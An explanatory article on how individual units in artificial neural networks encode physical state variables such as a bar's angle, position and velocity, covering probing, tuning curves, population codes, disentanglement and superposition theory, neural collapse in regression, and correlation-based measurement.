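# How individual units in neural networks encode orientation, position and velocity

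## What it means for a unit to encode a physical quantity

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another through intermediate lists called layers. Each number in a layer is the activation of a unit. A typical unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function such as the rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero. Image networks are usually built from convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image. In these layers, "unit" means a channel, which is the map of activations produced by one set of weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs serve some objective.

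Engineers choose a neural network's inputs, outputs and objective, but usually not what the units in between represent. Researchers who record those units still often find some whose activation varies with a physical quantity, such as the tilt of an object, the position of a robot in a room or the speed of a ball. They usually say that such a unit "encodes" the quantity. That word can refer to several claims of different strength, and a result that establishes one may not establish the others.

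Orientation, position and velocity are state variables, meaning continuous quantities that describe a physical situation. Networks often process them in regression or control tasks. In a regression task, the network outputs a continuous value, and training usually minimises the squared difference between that output and the correct value. In a control task, the network outputs actions that steer a physical or simulated system.

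The running example in this section is a network that receives a greyscale picture of a centred bar and reports the bar's angle θ. The bar has a dot at one end, because a plain bar would look the same at 30 degrees and 210 degrees. In *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, Woehrer (2026) trained sixteen network architectures on a harder version of this task, reporting how far a program had rotated a photograph. The best combination of network and output format had an average error of 0.81 degrees on a small set of scenes with clear cues to which way was up.

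### Input, target or neither

Suppose a unit in the middle of the bar network follows θ closely. How informative this is depends on θ's role in the task.

The variable may be an input. A controller meant to turn the bar upright might receive θ as a number, and a unit that follows θ may only pass that number along. A variable can also enter the input unintentionally. Many photographs are JPEG files, which are compressed in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels that leave a faint grid. Rotating a photograph rotates the grid too, so the grid in Woehrer's training pictures indicated the angle of rotation, up to a multiple of 90 degrees, whatever the pictures showed. On a large photo collection, the networks that sorted angles into bins learned to use the grid, while those that output continuous values largely did not. Compressing every picture again after the rotation suppressed the cue. Before that fix, a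 unit in such a network could have followed the angle without being sensitive to whether a house was upright.

The bar network is trained to output θ, so the layers just before the output must hold θ in some form. Finding it there mostly confirms that the training worked. The questions still worth asking are what form the code takes and how early in the network it appears.

Suppose a network instead receives two successive frames of a turning bar and learns to draw the third. No single frame shows the bar's angular velocity, and the training objective doesn't include it, but the network has to infer it to predict the third frame well. A unit that tracks angular velocity here is a more interesting discovery than a unit that tracks θ in a network trained to output θ.

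### Readable, carried by one unit, used

The weakest claim is that a state variable is readable from a layer. To test this, researchers freeze the network, record the layer's activations for many inputs, and fit a probe, a small model that predicts the variable from those activations. The probe is usually linear, so its prediction is a weighted sum of the units' activations. The variable is readable if the probe's predictions account for most of its variance on new inputs (a high R²).

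A linear probe can recover a quantity from a network that has not been trained to represent it. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, built a simulation in which two hidden numbers pass through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small network. With the network's weights left at their random starting values, a linear probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. This happens because a wide layer computes so many different functions of its input that some weighted sum of them approximates nearly any smooth target.

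Kutluozen and colleagues address this by also predicting the layer's activity from the state variables and measuring the share of its variance they explain. In the random network, that share levelled off near 0.2. In a network of 1,024 units that they had trained on the two numbers, with a penalty on large weights, it was 0.99. They acknowledge that this backward test is linear, so it also gives a low score to a variable that a layer encodes faithfully along a curve. For example, if a layer's activity traces a circle as the bar turns, the raw angle θ explains that activity poorly, but cos θ and sin θ together explain it perfectly.

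A stronger claim is that one unit carries the variable. A successful probe does not establish this, because it pools the whole layer. Nor is it enough that a unit's activation changes with θ, as the same unit may change just as much with the bar's contrast. Neuroscientists have dealt with this problem for decades, and Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort their evidence into four properties. Three of them relate a response r to a feature s and to other features n. Write H for the uncertainty about a quantity (its entropy) and I for the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another (their mutual information):

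- sensitivity, I(s; r) / H(s): how much of s an observer could infer from r;
- specificity, I(s; r) / H(r): how much of the variation in r comes from s;
- invariance, 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s): whether r still depends on n once s is fixed.

A unit that responds to both angle and contrast can be fairly sensitive to angle without being specific to it or invariant to contrast. All the results depend on which other features the experimenter included. If every steep bar in the test set is also bright, a unit that encodes brightness will appear to encode angle. For continuous variables, the formulas are more useful as definitions than as methods of calculation, because estimating entropies usually requires sorting values into bins, which introduces biases.

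The fourth property, functionality, corresponds to the strongest claim, that the network uses the variable. This claim fails, for example, if we add a unit to the bar network that computes θ perfectly and set all its outgoing weights to zero. The angle is readable and a single unit carries it, but removing that unit would not change the output. Recording the unit alongside θ would not reveal this. Pohl and colleagues stress that use is causal, and the most direct evidence comes from changing the response itself while leaving the stimulus alone. Their standard example is a 1990 experiment in which Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated neurons in a motion area of the monkey brain, and the animals' reports of which way a pattern was moving shifted towards the direction those neurons preferred. Such interventions are much easier in an artificial network, where one can remove a unit or hold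 its activation fixed (ablation), or overwrite the activation with the value it would take at 90 degrees and see whether the reported angle moves towards 90 (steering).

### Criteria for a world model

Much of the dispute over what networks represent concerns the phrase "world model". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition that separates the claims above and excludes trivial cases. The definition requires only that the network represent the current state of the world, not that it simulate the consequences of actions.

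The set-up has a world W, here the actual bar, and an observation function α that turns the world into input data X, here the picture. The network maps X to an output Y. Cut it at some layer, and it becomes two functions in sequence: f₁ from X to the layer's activations Z, and f₂ from Z to Y. Let M be a simplified description of the world, for the bar the pair (cos θ, sin θ), and let φ be the function that gives the correct description for each state of the world. The layer contains a world model if there is a function g from Z to M such that

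g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for every state w.

Without restrictions on g, this definition would be empty, because a complicated enough g could extract the angle from almost anything. The researcher therefore has to restrict g in advance to a class of simple functions. If the class is the linear functions, the definition amounts to a linear probe. If it contains only projections onto single coordinates, g returns the activation of one unit, and the claim is that this unit encodes the variable.

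To exclude trivial cases, a world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function extracts it directly from the input. The bar task fails this test if all bars are bright on a mid-grey ground. If we measure brightness relative to that grey, multiply every pixel by its signed horizontal distance from the centre and add up the results, the two halves of the bar cancel, leaving the dot's contribution, which is proportional to cos θ. Vertical distances give sin θ in the same way. Weighted sums of raw pixels therefore already yield the angle, so a linear probe that finds it in a hidden layer is no evidence that the network computed anything. The task passes the test if half of the bars and their dots are dark instead. Each dark picture is then the exact negative of a bright one, so every weighted sum flips its sign, and no weighted sum, with or without a constant added, gives the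 right cosine for both. To find the angle, the network must then compute more than a weighted sum of pixels.

The same care applies to velocity, because a network that receives an object's position at two successive moments already has velocity in its input, as the difference between the two positions. Li and colleagues cite Takens's theorem as the general result behind such cases. For many dynamical systems, a long enough window of one-dimensional observations contains a distorted copy of the complete state. When the input and the layer differ so much in size that "equally simple" is hard to judge, they suggest testing whether a probe does as well on a random function of the input. That comparison seems almost obligatory given the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues.

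A world model is *emergent* if no simple function extracts it from the output either. Networks trained to output the state variable fail this condition, including the bar network, whose output is the angle. The condition is too strict for deciding which networks to include in a study of codes, because a network that has to output an angle may still represent it internally in several quite different ways. It matters when someone cites a unit as evidence that a network has learned something about the world that it wasn't trained to output.

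Finally, a world model is *causal* if its value determines some non-constant aspect of the output, and *causally complete* if it determines the whole output. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when they held the unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The unit is therefore a causal model of the reviewer's mood, but it is far from causally complete, since mood alone does not determine the next character. A later study questioned how much the unit contributes to prediction, but its results were unclear. Li and colleagues also allow for *local* world models, which hold only for some states of the world, and suspect that general-purpose systems will have only local ones.

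### The forms a code can take

The vocabulary for describing codes comes from recordings of single neurons. Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex whose firing rate depended on the orientation of an edge, and researchers later found head-direction cells, which fire when an animal faces a particular way. A cell's tuning curve is its average activity r as a function of the state variable x, f(x) = E[r | x]. The same definition applies to artificial units.

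**Monotone codes.** In the simplest code activity rises or falls steadily with the variable:

r = a + bx.

If a unit's activation r changes linearly with a quantity x, so that r = a + bx, that unit alone is enough to recover the value as x = (r − a) / b. With a rectifier, the code becomes r = max(0, a + bx), which is flat below a threshold, so covering the full range takes a second unit with the opposite slope. Monotone codes, in which activation only rises or only falls as the quantity increases, suit quantities that lie along a line, such as speed or distance.

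Angles wrap around, so a unit whose activity is proportional to angle has to jump between the top and bottom of its range at 360 degrees. If the unit encodes a bar's angle as r = θ / 360, its activity is 0.997 at 359 degrees and 0.003 at 1 degree, although the two bars differ by only 2 degrees. The average of these activities is 0.5, which stands for 180 degrees, a bar pointing the wrong way. Such averages arise in ordinary training. If a blurred picture is equally likely to show 359 or 1 degrees, the output that minimises the expected squared error is the mean of the two. A loss function that measures error the short way round the circle, min(|d|, 360 − |d|) for a numerical difference d, treats the two angles as close, but the output still has to jump between them. *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (2018) attributes the difficulty to this jump. As a rotation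 shrinks to nothing, its angle tends to 0 from one side and to 360 degrees from the other, and a function with such a jump can be harder for networks to fit. In *Handling Object Symmetries in CNN-based Pose Estimation* (2020), a convolutional network trained on a target of this kind approximated the jump with a steep transition.

**Sine and cosine pairs.** Two units solve the problem:

r₁ = cos θ, r₂ = sin θ.

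As the bar turns, the pair of activities (cos θ, sin θ) moves around a circle without a jump. This circle is the manifold of the code, the set of activity patterns that a layer passes through as the state variable changes. The average of the patterns for 359 and 1 degrees points to 0 degrees, the correct midpoint. Neither activity determines the angle alone, since cos θ is the same at 30 and 330 degrees, but the two-argument arctangent of the pair recovers it.

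The cosine and sine pair is one of several related ways to encode an angle. One of Woehrer's output formats uses three units with cosines a third of a turn apart, which at 30 degrees take the values 0.866, −0.866 and 0. A plain bar without its dot looks the same after half a turn, so its angle is doubled and encoded as cos 2θ and sin 2θ, which gives 30 and 210 degrees the same values. *Handling Object Symmetries in CNN-based Pose Estimation* gives the general rule that if an object looks the same n times per turn, its angle should be multiplied by n before being turned into a vector.

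**Bump-shaped tuning.** Here each unit has a preferred value and responds less as the variable moves away from it. For a position x and an angle θ, common formulas are

r = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σ²) and r = exp(κ(cos(θ − θᵢ) − 1)),

where xᵢ or θᵢ is the preferred value, and σ or κ sets the width. A single bump is ambiguous, because the unit responds equally to bars tilted by the same amount to either side of its preferred angle. It is also least informative where it is most active. With noise of constant size, what a unit reveals about a small change depends on the squared slope of its tuning curve, and at the peak the slope is zero.

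A population code avoids both problems by giving many units different preferred values. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, work out how the width of the bumps affects such a code. Doubling the width doubles the number of units that respond to a given angle but halves every slope, so the information about small changes falls by half. For a position on a plane, doubling the width quadruples the number of responding units, which offsets the shallower slopes and leaves the information unchanged.

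For example, a population code could have eight units with preferred angles 45 degrees apart. Each unit has rectified cosine tuning, r = max(0, cos(θ − θᵢ)), a broad bump that is zero over half of the circle. If the input is a bar at 30 degrees, we can decode its angle by drawing an arrow for each unit in its preferred direction, with a length equal to its activity, and adding up the arrows.

| Preferred angle | Activity | Horizontal part | Vertical part |
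|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.966 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| 90° | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 315° | 0.259 | 0.183 | −0.183 |
| 135°, 180°, 225°, 270° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 1.732 | 1.000 |

The sum (1.732, 1.000) points to exactly 30 degrees, although no unit prefers 30 and the most active one prefers 45. Neuroscientists call this sum the population vector. *An uncertainty principle for neural coding* (2019) decodes simulated head-direction cells similarly. One weighted sum of firing rates estimates the sine of the head angle, another estimates the cosine, and an arctangent converts the two into an angle. So a linear readout can recover the sine and cosine of an angle from a bump code.

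The method depends on an even spread of preferred angles. Without the 45-degree unit, the sum of the remaining arrows points to about 17 degrees. *Approximate Methods for State-Space Models* (2010) states that, for units with cosine tuning, the population vector converges on the true direction as the number of units grows if the preferred directions are uniform, and is generally biased if they are not. The seven remaining units still hold the information, and a decoder with weights fitted to them would do better than the plain sum.

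**Joint tuning.** Units often depend on two variables at once. The dependence may be additive, as in r = a + bx + cv for a position x and a velocity v, or multiplicative, as when the height of an angle bump grows with speed. One such unit does not determine both variables, but two additive units with different ratios of b to c do, because they give two equations in two unknowns.

Multiplicative tuning can completely hide a variable from a simple analysis. In the earlier example, the bars are bright in half of the pictures and dark in the other half. A first-layer unit that computes the weighted sum of pixels described earlier, without a rectifier, has activity p cos θ up to a scale factor, where p is +1 for bright bars and −1 for dark ones. Averaged over all pictures, its tuning curve is flat and its correlation with cos θ is zero, even though its activity is exactly proportional to cos θ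 among the bright bars. Pohl and colleagues describe the extreme case, a binary response that is on when exactly one of two features is present. If the features are independent and each is present half of the time, the response carries no information about either feature alone, but it fully determines each one once the other is known.

**Distributed codes.** In a distributed code a combination of units yields the variable but no single unit does. Suppose that x is the variable of interest, that u is something unrelated with the same variance, and that two units compute

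r₁ = x + 10u, r₂ = x − 10u.

Each of the two units has a correlation of about 0.1 with x, so someone searching the layer one unit at a time would overlook both. Yet half their sum is exactly x. In a real layer, the combination may include hundreds of units.

This code differs from one with a dedicated unit only in the choice of axes. A layer's activity can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Rotating all the points together preserves the distances between them, and therefore what a linear probe can extract, but it turns each unit's tuning curve into a mixture of the old ones. Kriegeskorte and Wei note that tuning determines geometry, but different tunings can produce the same geometry. A claim that one unit carries a variable therefore needs evidence about that particular unit, however well a probe performs on the layer.

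### How many dimensions a readout needs

*Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (Slatton, Chou and Chung, 2026) quantifies how readable a variable is, in a way that does not depend on the form of the code. When the bar stays at one angle and everything else varies, such as its contrast, its thickness and the background, the layer's activity scatters over a cloud of points, which the paper calls a manifold. Each of P values of the state variable has its own cloud. A linear readout succeeds if a single set of weights maps every point in every cloud to within a tolerance ε of the correct value.

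Next, squeeze the activity into fewer dimensions by projecting it onto a random subspace, and check whether a successful readout still exists. The smallest number of dimensions at which one exists at least half of the time is the critical dimension, N_crit, and the regression capacity is

P / N_crit.

A high capacity means a few random mixtures of the units are enough to read out the quantity. Capacity rises with the tolerance, which is the error allowed in the readout. In the theory's simplest model, where each cloud is a single random point and the readout has to be exact, capacity equals 1, because N units can fit arbitrary values at up to N independent points. For spherical clouds, capacity falls as their radius and number of dimensions grow. When a layer's response to a given angle varies more with the background, the readout needs more dimensions to cancel that variation.

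Slatton and colleagues applied the measure to recordings from two stages of the macaque visual pathway, area V4 and the later inferior temporal cortex (IT), made while the monkeys looked at pictures of objects on varied backgrounds. They divided each of three variables, the object's size, horizontal position and vertical position, into five intervals with 15 pictures each. Capacity rose for all three variables from the raw pixels to V4 and again from V4 to IT. An earlier analysis of these recordings had found the same order with ordinary decoders. The later areas cannot hold more information about an object's position than the picture does, but along the pathway position becomes more separate from the background and takes fewer dimensions to extract.

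The capacity describes only the recorded responses. A readout that fits all of them may still fail on new pictures, which the older decoders tested for. Because the projections are random, rotating the population doesn't change the capacity, so it would be the same whether one neuron in IT carried an object's horizontal position or a thousand shared it. It would also be the same if no later stage of the brain used the position.

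## Why training puts a quantity on one unit or spreads it over many

Rotating a layer's activity can leave a network's output unchanged, as well as what a linear probe can extract. Suppose one layer of the bar network computes h = Wx, a weighted sum with no nonlinearity, and the next layer computes Vh + b. Choose any rotation matrix Q, and replace W with QW and V with VQᵀ. The next layer's result is then

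VQᵀQWx + b = VWx + b,

because QᵀQ is the identity. The original network may have one unit for cos θ and another for the bar's contrast, while both units of the rotated network mix the two, yet every picture gives the same answer. The usual penalties are also the same for both networks, since rotation preserves the sum of squared weights (which weight decay keeps small) and the sum of squared activity. Nothing in the training objective favours a unit that carries cos θ alone.

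An activation function that acts on each unit separately breaks this symmetry. For example, a rectifier turns the activity (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the activity by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the rectifier leaves unchanged, and undoing the rotation gives back (1, −1). The next layer now receives a different input, so the rotated network no longer computes the same function as the original. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the directions of its units differ from all other directions. This makes it sensible to ask whether variables line up with units, but it doesn't guarantee that they do, and often they don't.

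### The cost of keeping activity non-negative

Training may represent each variable in separate units because mixing variables within units takes more activity. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) prove a result of this kind in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* for units whose activity cannot go below zero, such as biological neurons and rectified units.

A small example contains most of the argument. Let x and y be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let two non-negative units carry them. With one variable per unit, r₁ = x and r₂ = y, each unit has a mean squared activity of 1/3, and the total is 2/3. A 45-degree mixture is

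r₁ = (x + y) / √2, r₂ = (x − y) / √2 + 1/√2.

The offset 1/√2 is the smallest that keeps r₂ from going negative, since x − y can fall to −1. Each unit now has a mean squared activity of 7/12, and the total is 7/6. Splitting the totals into variance and squared means shows where the extra cost comes from:

| Variables | Code | Total variance | Sum of squared means | Mean squared activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
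| Independent | One variable per unit | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Independent | 45-degree mixture | 1/6 | 1 | 7/6 |
| Always equal | One variable per unit | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Always equal | 45-degree mixture | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Rotation does not change the variance. The mixture requires more activity because its offset has to cover the worst case, x = 0 and y = 1. If x and y are always equal, that case never occurs, so r₂ needs no offset and separate units no longer have an advantage.

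The general theorem has k independent variables e, each with mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. The units' activity is linear in the variables, z = Me + b, and never negative. Its total variance is fixed at C, because otherwise the cheapest code would be silence. With the smallest possible offsets, the mean squared activity is

(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|.

Only the second term depends on how the variables are distributed over the units, and it is zero exactly when every unit depends on at most one variable. In the example, a² is 1/4, so the first term is 2/3, and the second is 1/2 for the mixture. The prediction is therefore that each unit depends on at most one variable, although several units may share the same variable without increasing either term.

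In a second theorem, the layer receives only a mixture of the variables, and a readout with a fixed sum of squared weights must reconstruct that mixture exactly. If the mixing directions are orthogonal and equally long, the code with the lowest mean total squared activity again gives each unit at most one variable. Whittington and colleagues later corrected this theorem, which holds only if the units are linear in the variables. Their counterexample has two independent variables, uniform between −1 and 1, and the mixtures u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. Four rectified units compute max(0, u), max(0, −u), max(0, v) and max(0, −v). Each unit depends on both variables, yet the mean total squared activity is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same readout budget. Opposed pairs need no offset, and the squares of each pair add up to u² or v². Pairs built directly on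 e₁ and e₂ would also give 2/3, so rotating a code of this form again leaves this activity unchanged.

For networks with nonlinear codes, the evidence therefore comes from experiments. Whittington and colleagues first trained linear networks to turn a rotated mixture of six independent variables into another mixture of them. With non-negative activity, an activity penalty and a weight penalty, the hidden units separated into groups, each encoding one variable. When any of the three constraints was removed, units mixed variables again. In rectified networks with five hidden layers, every layer separated the variables when the inputs were linear mixtures. When the researchers cubed the inputs, only the later layers separated them. That fits the corrected theorem, since the early layers have to undo the cubing before activity can be linear in the variables.

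### Range matters more than independence

Independence is a stronger condition than the argument needs. Only the extreme combinations of values set the offset, so what matters is whether those combinations occur. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, turn this into a necessary and sufficient condition for any finite dataset, again for a linear, non-negative code that reconstructs its variables exactly at the lowest cost in activity and weights. Subtract the mean from each variable s, and flip its sign if necessary so that its minimum lies no further from zero than its maximum. Every unit of the optimal code carries at most one variable if and only if, for all weights w that combine several variables,

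(min w·s)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)².

The angle brackets are averages over the dataset. The right-hand side is the total squared offset of separate units. The left-hand side is the squared offset of a mixed unit plus a correction for correlated variables. For two uncorrelated variables that range from −1/2 to 1/2, with w = (1, 1), the right-hand side is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. If both variables can be −1/2 at once, the left-hand side is 1, so separate units give the lower value. If the smallest sum in the dataset is −0.7, the left-hand side is 0.49, and the optimal code mixes the variables. When every corner of the joint range occurs, the optimal code separates the variables, however strongly they correlate.

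The condition also applies to the pair cos θ and sin θ, whose joint range is a circle, which has no corners. If all bar angles are equally common, a non-negative unit 1 + cos(θ − φ) has a mean squared activity of 1.5 for every preferred angle φ. Two units with preferred angles 90 degrees apart therefore have a total mean squared activity of 3, however the pair is rotated. The penalty on activity may keep a bar's angle and contrast on separate units, but it doesn't determine which angles the angle units prefer.

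Dorrell and colleagues tested the role of corners on networks that the theorem does not cover. One rectified network took images with a single lit pixel and output which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine places it occupied within that region. With penalties on activity and weights, units specialised in one of the two labels when the labels were independent. Removing corners of the joint range made the units increasingly mixed, but removing the diagonal did not. Correlating the labels while keeping the full range mixed the units less than removing corners did, even when the labels were equally dependent in both cases. The same pattern appeared in a nonlinear autoencoder (a network that reconstructs its input) and in an image autoencoder with different but related constraints.

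A recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself at each step, had to output its position and its displacement from a reward, given a sequence of movements. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in the rest it was in one of two fixed places. Separate units encoded position and reward even as the share of rooms with fixed places rose, and units mixed the two only when every room was of this kind. Even a few rooms where the reward can be anywhere make every combination of position and reward possible. In the theory, combinations count however rare they are, so a single sample can change the optimal code. But Dorrell and colleagues found that a code ignores very improbable samples if some reconstruction error is allowed.

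Their work also shows how a unit that carries one variable can appear to carry several. They trained a recurrent network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in every combination, and each unit came to carry the displacement of one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would find that the units for the third responded to both, because the third object's position correlates with theirs.

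### Pressures towards mixing

Most networks train without an explicit penalty on activity, so offsets add little to the loss. Elhage and colleagues added a rectifier to the hidden layer of a small network that had to reproduce its input. When the hidden units had adjustable offsets, training made all the offsets positive. This kept the units in the range where a rectifier leaves its input unchanged, so the layer behaved linearly. A rectifier on its own therefore need not produce dedicated units.

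Another pressure is a shortage of units. If a layer has fewer units than there are useful variables, it can drop some of them or store them in overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues call the second option superposition. In their basic model, n features x pass through a hidden layer of m < n units and out again:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU is the rectifier. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1.

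With two features and one hidden unit, the network can store the difference h = x₁ − x₂ and output max(0, h) and max(0, −h). Both outputs are correct when only one feature is active, but each is off by the smaller of the two values when both are. If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other, the expected squared error is 0.05² × 1/3, or about 0.0008. Dedicating the unit to one feature and outputting the mean of the other gives about 0.016. If the features are always active, the dedicated unit is better, with an error of 0.083 compared with 0.33 for the shared unit. Sharing has the lower error of the two as long as each feature is active less than about 57 per cent of the time.

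The larger models behaved the same way. With 20 dense features and five hidden units, the network represented the five most important features in orthogonal directions and ignored the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first in opposite pairs and then in more complicated arrangements. The hidden layer in these models is linear, so the result concerns only directions. In the version with ten features and five rectified hidden units, many units carried a single feature when the features were dense. When the features were sparser, more units carried several, and one network could contain both kinds of unit.

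It is unclear how far superposition applies to state variables. The bar's angle has a value in every picture, so it is a dense variable, and superposition gives little reason to expect it to share a unit because the network has too few units. In a network that handles thousands of kinds of objects, the tilt of any one kind matters only occasionally, so it is a sparse variable, and a unit that encodes it may well respond to something unrelated at other times.

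Elhage and colleagues found that when a network has enough dimensions, it represents features that tend to be active together in orthogonal directions. When it has too few, it may keep only the scaled sum of two such features, (a + b)/√2, and discard their difference. The activation of a unit aligned with that sum varies with both features, but isn't enough to recover the value of either.

### Many tasks make variables readable

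Another line of theory explains why hidden variables become linearly readable, but makes no claim about individual units. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) studies a network that makes several yes-or-no decisions about a hidden state with D dimensions, such as a position. The network receives a series of noisy measurements of the state, scrambled by a fixed function that never maps two different measurements to the same input. Each decision is about which side of a boundary the state lies on, where the boundary is a line in two dimensions or a flat surface in more. The network outputs a probability for each answer.

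The proof treats these probabilities as distances. Write μ for the best estimate of the state after t measurements with noise σ, and describe boundary i by a unit vector cᵢ and an offset bᵢ. An optimal network outputs

pᵢ = Φ(√t (cᵢ·μ − bᵢ) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that σ is 0.2 and the network has received four measurements, so that σ/√t is 0.1. If it gives a probability of 0.84 that an object is to the right of the centre, the estimated position is one standard error, or 0.1, to the right. A probability of 0.5 that the object is above the centre puts it level with the centre. The two outputs together fix the position at (0.1, 0).

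The same reasoning applies to any optimal network if there are at least as many tasks as dimensions and the boundaries together test every direction. If the outputs are sigmoid functions of weighted sums of the units' activity, the estimate μ is also approximately such a sum, because a sigmoid has nearly the same shape as Φ. The noise is essential because without it every probability would be 0 or 1, which reveals the side of the boundary but not the distance from it. As the number of randomly placed boundaries grows, the directions that carry the different variables also become orthogonal.

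Vafidis and colleagues tested this on recurrent networks trained on two-dimensional states. A linear probe fitted on three quadrants of the state space reached a median R² of 0.96 on the fourth, compared with 0.97 when fitted on all four. Transformers also did well once the number of tasks matched the number of dimensions. Yet individual units in both kinds of network responded to both variables. The recurrent units were rectified and could have specialised in one variable, so the experiment supports the theorem's guarantee that each variable can be read from a direction in the network's activity, but it does not support a single-unit code.

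*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) shows that keeping variables in separate units improves generalisation in multi-task learning when a penalty keeps each task's readout sparse. Without the penalty, ordinary fitting of the readouts gives the same model for this code and for any invertible linear mixture of it. With sparse readouts, a task that depends on position alone can then read a few position units and ignore the rest, which is impossible if every unit mixes position with everything else.

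### What regression does to the last layer

Networks trained to output physical quantities show a particularly simple structure just before the output. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, examined six datasets. In three, the network received a simulated robot's joint angles and velocities and reproduced the joint torques of an expert controller. Two came from a driving simulator, where the network predicted either speed alone or both speed and steering angle from camera images. In the last, the network estimated age from photographs of faces.

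When networks were trained to output n quantities, the last hidden layer's activity collapsed onto a subspace of about n dimensions, even in the robot networks, where that layer had 256 units. The weight vectors that read out the n quantities spanned the same subspace. The covariance of the targets determined the lengths of these vectors and the angles between them, so the vectors were orthogonal when the targets were uncorrelated. All of this happened only with weight decay, though a small amount was enough.

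Their explanation replaces everything before the last layer with free variables, on the assumption that a large enough network could produce any activity h for each training example. They then minimise the squared error plus penalties on the squared activity and the squared output weights. For a single target y with mean ȳ, and penalties that aren't too large, the optimum is

h = k(y − ȳ)e,

where k is a constant and e can be any vector of length 1. Choosing e = (1, 0, 0, …) puts the quantity on one unit, and choosing equal entries spreads it over the whole layer. Both have exactly the same loss. With several targets the optimum is likewise free up to a rotation. The result therefore predicts readable directions and leaves open whether any unit carries a target alone.

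This model has an activity penalty like the one in the energy argument, but it allows negative activity, so the penalty favors no particular axes. A rectified layer could not reach the optimum exactly, because y − ȳ is negative for some examples. It would need offsets or opposed pairs of units, which may bring back some preference among the axes.

For the bar network, the format of the target determines the shape of the code. If the network outputs cos θ and sin θ and all angles are equally common, the two targets are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The model's optimum is a circle in a plane of the last layer's activity, and that plane can have any orientation relative to the units. If the network outputs the raw angle, the optimum is a line, with 1 degree and 359 degrees at opposite ends. Collapse also removes most variation unrelated to the targets, so the bar's contrast should be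 easier to find in an earlier layer.

### Specialised units without an activation function

If an elementwise nonlinearity were the only source of preferred axes, layers without one should have no specialised units. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, tested this with image networks and brain scans of one person looking at photographs. They predicted the scanned activity from a layer's units, then refitted the prediction using only the units with the largest weights. If a few units account for most of the prediction, randomly rotating the layer's activity should spread their contribution across more units and make predictions from a small selection less accurate.

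Individual units specialised in several networks, including transformers whose layers end without an activation function. For some of those transformers, a few original units predicted as well as the same number of principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance. One transformer design showed more specialisation when trained to match images with captions, or trained without labels, than when trained to classify images, so architecture alone did not determine how much units specialised.

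Robinson and Bonner's leading explanation is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent treats a rotated network the same as the original. Adam, the most common optimiser for transformers, scales each weight's step by a running record of that weight's gradients, so its steps depend on the choice of axes even when the loss does not. Robinson and Bonner did not compare optimisers themselves. Their measure of specialisation is also based on how few units are needed to predict brain activity, so a unit they count as specialised may still mix position with shape, or track no physical quantity at all.

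## Measuring encoding by correlation

Since training may put a quantity on one unit or spread it over many, researchers have to check the units themselves. The simplest check is to correlate each unit's activation with the quantity. For the bar network, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a few hundred pictures, choosing the bar's angle, contrast, thickness and background independently of one another.
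2. Freeze the weights, run the pictures through the network and store every unit's activation. A convolutional channel has one activation per image location, so reduce it to a single number first, such as its mean.
3. Sort the pictures into bins by the state variable and average each unit's activation in each bin. This gives the tuning curve. Then compute the correlation.
4. Compute the correlation again under a null, a condition in which any relationship is accidental, for example after shuffling the angles among the pictures.
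5. Measure the units that passed once more on new pictures.

For samples with state variable x and activation r, the Pearson correlation is

ρ = Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)²).

It runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the activation's variance that a straight line in x explains.

The last step is needed because picking the best of many units inflates the measured correlation. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent units, all unrelated to x, and the experimenter uses 300 pictures. The best unit will typically have an absolute correlation with x of about 0.2. On 300 new pictures, its expected correlation is zero.

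### Codes that are not straight lines

A Pearson correlation of 0.82 can come from a noisy linear relationship or an exact nonlinear one. For example, if x is uniform between 0 and 1 and a unit computes r = x⁵, the correlation is 0.82 even though x determines r exactly. Rank correlation, which applies the same formula to the values' ranks, is 1 in this case. It suits any code in which r only rises or only falls as x increases.

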